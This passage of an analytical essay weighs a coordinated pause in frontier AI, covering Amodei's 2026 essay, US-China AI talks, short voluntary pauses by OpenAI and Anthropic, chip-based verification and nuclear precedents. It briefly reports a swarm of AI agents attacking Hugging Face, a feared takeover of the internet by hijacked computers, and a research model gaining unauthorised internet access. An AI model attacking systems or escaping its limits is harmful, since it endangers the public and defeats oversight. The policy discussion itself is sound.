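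Amodei (2026) followed on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

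The essay's plan has three steps. The first is to place outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination would need government help because they are legally difficult. For example, competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with close attention to whether anyone could verify compliance.

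Amodei does not ask for a halt. He argues in the essay that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how an AI agent might deceive people or escape control. He considers current models far more informative and argues that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of a pause could use the same argument, since a halt would also give researchers time to study existing models.

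The essay's treatment of China makes the third step harder. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model). In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, and how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming lead. A Chinese official may value a slowdown that preserves the American lead at much less than the 3 in the table.

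Murphy (2026), in *Altman, Musk Back Anthropic's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that two of Amodei's main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, had backed his call on the day the essay appeared. The essay came days after an Anthropic employee resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". The agreement of three rival chief executives weakens the claim that nobody in the industry would consider slowing down. But they gave up nothing by agreeing, and each company would benefit if only the others slowed. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was telling potential investors about a $30 trillion market.

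### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Three days after the essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said that the United States would lose its edge to China under a moratorium, and he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. He also said that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. That advice is hard to reconcile with his objection to a moratorium, because if every leading American company slowed down, China would catch up just as it would under a moratorium.

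Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead of China. President Trump said more starkly that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Someone who believes this places a very high value on racing alone, and will not be swayed by warnings about losing control of AI unless they believe those warnings.

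China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Qi (2026) interviewed Chinese analysts for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times. They thought Amodei and Johnson both wanted to contain China and differed only about how. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving quickly, and predicted, "No company will actually slow down." To support Ma's point about Chinese models, Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent.

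Chinese leaders have not rejected restraint in general. During a visit to Washington in September, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, Xi again called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules. A government slightly behind in AI has an interest in rules that would restrain the country ahead, so Xi's appeals don't prove that China would accept limits on its own developers. But they make it harder to assume that China would refuse to negotiate.

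John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". Neither government had given the other much reason to believe that. Each could cite the other's statements as a reason to continue, which is how two countries can stay in a race that both would prefer to leave.

### What the talks produced

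*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. During Xi's state visit that month, they agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

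Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the United States and China would keep competing but would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This widened a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

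These agreements don't limit what either country may build. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

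The talks could still provide some assurance. Countries that share testing methods may come to agree on which models are dangerous, which could bring their estimates of the payoffs closer together. An incident channel lets one government tell the other about an escaped agent before anyone mistakes it for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first agreement limiting nuclear arms, so an early channel doesn't mean limits will follow soon.

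At home, the Trump administration and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sees the accord as support for steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Such auditors could later check whether companies were keeping to a slowdown. The accord does not require a slowdown, and Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that might.

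### OpenAI and Anthropic hold back alone

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for a law or for its rivals to join in. Axios reported that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Later, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training has since run without live internet access, and a central system can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

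The pauses disprove the strongest claim about competition, that no leading developer would ever stop training while its rivals continued. They also show that stopping is technically simple and that a company can restart afterwards. In these respects they are closer to a frontier pause than any facial recognition ban is, because they interrupted development itself.

But these pauses were very short. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by three months and the rival keeps working at the same speed. An 11-day halt would use up about 12 per cent of the lead, while a six-month halt would leave the company three months behind. OpenAI could also treat the September pause as a repair, since it had a specific fault to fix and resumed once it had made changes. A pause meant to last until researchers understood how to control much more capable models would have no obvious end. OpenAI's willingness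 to stop for 11 days is therefore weak evidence that it would stop for a year.

Anthropic's delay was longer, and no particular incident prompted it. On November 30 the company said it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. More than 100 technical staff moved from work on more capable models to safety projects.

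Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, and it wants other companies to slow down too (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that expects its rivals to ignore a rule has good reason to follow only a mild version of it, so the gap roughly indicates how much competition limits voluntary restraint.

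Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the delay. Shareholders may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered, or that a safety lapse would cost more than a delay. Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was wrong by then, although Anthropic kept selling and using its existing models, and only a handful of outsiders could check how much work had stopped.

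Neither company supports a long halt as a result. In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons included the danger of letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

### Trade pressure and chip monitoring

If China won't slow down out of fear, the United States might try to change China's payoffs. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to bring it to a mutual deal. In the first table, a penalty worth more than 1 to China would reduce its payoff from racing alone to less than 3, so China would prefer to hold back if it expected the United States to do the same.

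A threat works only if the other side believes it and can't easily escape the damage. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, the United States has leverage for now, but each new restriction gives China another reason to stop depending on American chips. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of the rare earths that many industries need. And a penalty meant to secure a mutual deal would have to end once China complied, or China would gain nothing by agreeing.

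Pressure may bring a country into an agreement, but inspectors would still have to check that it was complying. AI chips make this easier because frontier training needs so many of them. A few companies design the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, so governments could require a record of where each chip goes. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. Inspectors would also need to find out whether the chips were training a forbidden model or only running existing ones.

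The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the numbers that make up the model it was working on. Developers would record how they trained each model, including the data and settings. Inspectors would take snapshots from a random sample of chips, match them to the declared runs, and repeat short stretches of training to check the records. If a country secretly used 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them, well above the one-in-three detection rate that was enough in the payoff example.

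Random checks work only on chips that inspectors know about, so smuggled or undeclared chips are the main weakness. How much they matter depends on the pause's compute ceiling. The draft superintelligence treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. A modern AI chip can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run at that ceiling would take 1,000 chips about a month, or 100 chips about ten months. A run a thousand times larger would take 100,000 chips about ten months. Hiding 100,000 chips from a foreign intelligence service would be very hard, but 100 chips fit in a few equipment racks. A ceiling near the current frontier would be much easier to verify than the treaty's ceiling.

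Chip monitoring also can't detect new ideas, so inspectors enforcing limits on research might have to interview scientists or read company records. States would resist this more strongly than a count of their chips, and no facial recognition ban has needed such inspections.

### Why the option may shrink

*The Closing Window* (August 2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so. Better training methods are one reason this could happen. If they cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, and inspectors would have to search for much smaller sites.

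Finished models spread as well. Chinese companies released freely downloadable models in the summer of 2026 that came close to the American frontier, according to a JPMorgan analysis that Qi quotes. No later agreement could retrieve those copies. Automated research might make a pause even less feasible by letting a small group with enough chips make progress that once took hundreds of scientists, who might have leaked news of a secret project.

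Other changes might make a halt easier to agree to. Companies now have outside evaluators, and the United States and China are discussing AI incidents. More incidents could also persuade governments that racing alone is worth less than they had assumed. But a halt might become harder to enforce at the same time, which is an argument for preparing verification early. A government can do that even if it doubts it will ever want a pause.

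Cities face much less time pressure. The San Diego council could switch off the city's plate readers after three years of use because the police still answered to the council. Boston could have passed its ban in 2025 instead of 2020 and still stopped its detectives from using facial recognition software.

### Restraint in the nuclear age

Nuclear weapons offer better evidence about rivalry, because states that limited them often had armed opponents. Sweden, which faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic, began secret research on a bomb soon after the Second World War, and in 1954 its supreme military commander publicly called for nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and opponents of the bomb within the party, especially its women's federation, joined peace campaigners in a long public debate. The government postponed a decision in the late 1950s, and in 1968 Sweden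 gave up the option by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Sweden decided against nuclear weapons that it could probably have built and that its military wanted, although a hostile neighbour, the Soviet Union, already had them. This is a stronger case of restraint than a city's ban on facial recognition. But Swedish leaders had other reasons to hold back. A bomb would have taken money from conventional forces, the United States discouraged the programme, and many officials expected American help in a war with the Soviets. Sweden's decision also left the superpowers free to develop larger weapons. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a middle-sized country deciding not to train a frontier model, which would not slow the United States or China.

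Kazakhstan is a better example of stopping development. The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan, between 1949 and 1989. In February 1989, after underground tests leaked radioactive gas, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a protest movement that soon collected more than a million signatures. The authorities cancelled most of that year's remaining tests, and the last took place in October. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the republic's leader, closed the site in August 1991.

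The protesters disrupted the Soviet weapons programme while the United States, a nuclear-armed rival, was still testing. However, the Soviet Union was weakening, and Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted better relations with the West. The existing Soviet arsenal also still deterred an attack, so forgoing further tests did not leave the country with anything close to the zero in the table. An AI developer that stops may fear that its current models will soon be worth little.

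The American nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s asked for something very close to a coordinated frontier pause. It wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify the other's compliance. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983. The Senate did not, and the two countries never adopted a freeze. In 1987, however, they signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles, with inspectors stationed on each other's territory.

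Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has studied protests against technology as precedents for an AI pause, has tried to estimate how much protesters contributed in Sweden, Kazakhstan and the freeze campaign. Such estimates depend heavily on judgement because nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests. Historians still disagree about how much public pressure, Soviet weakness and the two leaders' own convictions each contributed to the 1987 treaty. Choosing well-known campaigns also leaves out forgotten ones that achieved nothing. The three cases can show that protest is compatible with restraint under rivalry, but they are not enough to reliably estimate how likely protest is to work for AI.

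Other nuclear episodes show more directly how rivals respond to each other. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing without a treaty or any agreed inspections. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would resume testing. It did so within days and soon exploded the largest bomb ever tested. An unverified pause between enemies can therefore last for years and then end with almost no warning. In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere, and less than two months later the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. His announcement shows that one side's restraint can help produce an agreement, and Amodei hopes Anthropic's voluntary steps will do the same.

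President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that bans such weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States still did not restart its programme, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. A government that saw AI as decisive would worry much more about a rival's secret programme.

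The test halts and the freeze proposal are better precedents for a frontier pause than San Francisco's ordinance, because they concerned development and required governments to consider how an enemy would respond. They match less well on commerce, since governments owned the bombs and no company needed further tests to repay its lenders. Verification was also easier in some ways. Foreign seismometers can detect a large underground test, while a training run produces no signal that distinguishes it from ordinary use of the same chips. The facial recognition bans are closer to a pause in that elected officials refused a commercial AI product. Evidence that restraint can survive a foreign rival has to come from the nuclear cases, which include both a treaty that followed one side's first step and a three-year halt that collapsed in days.
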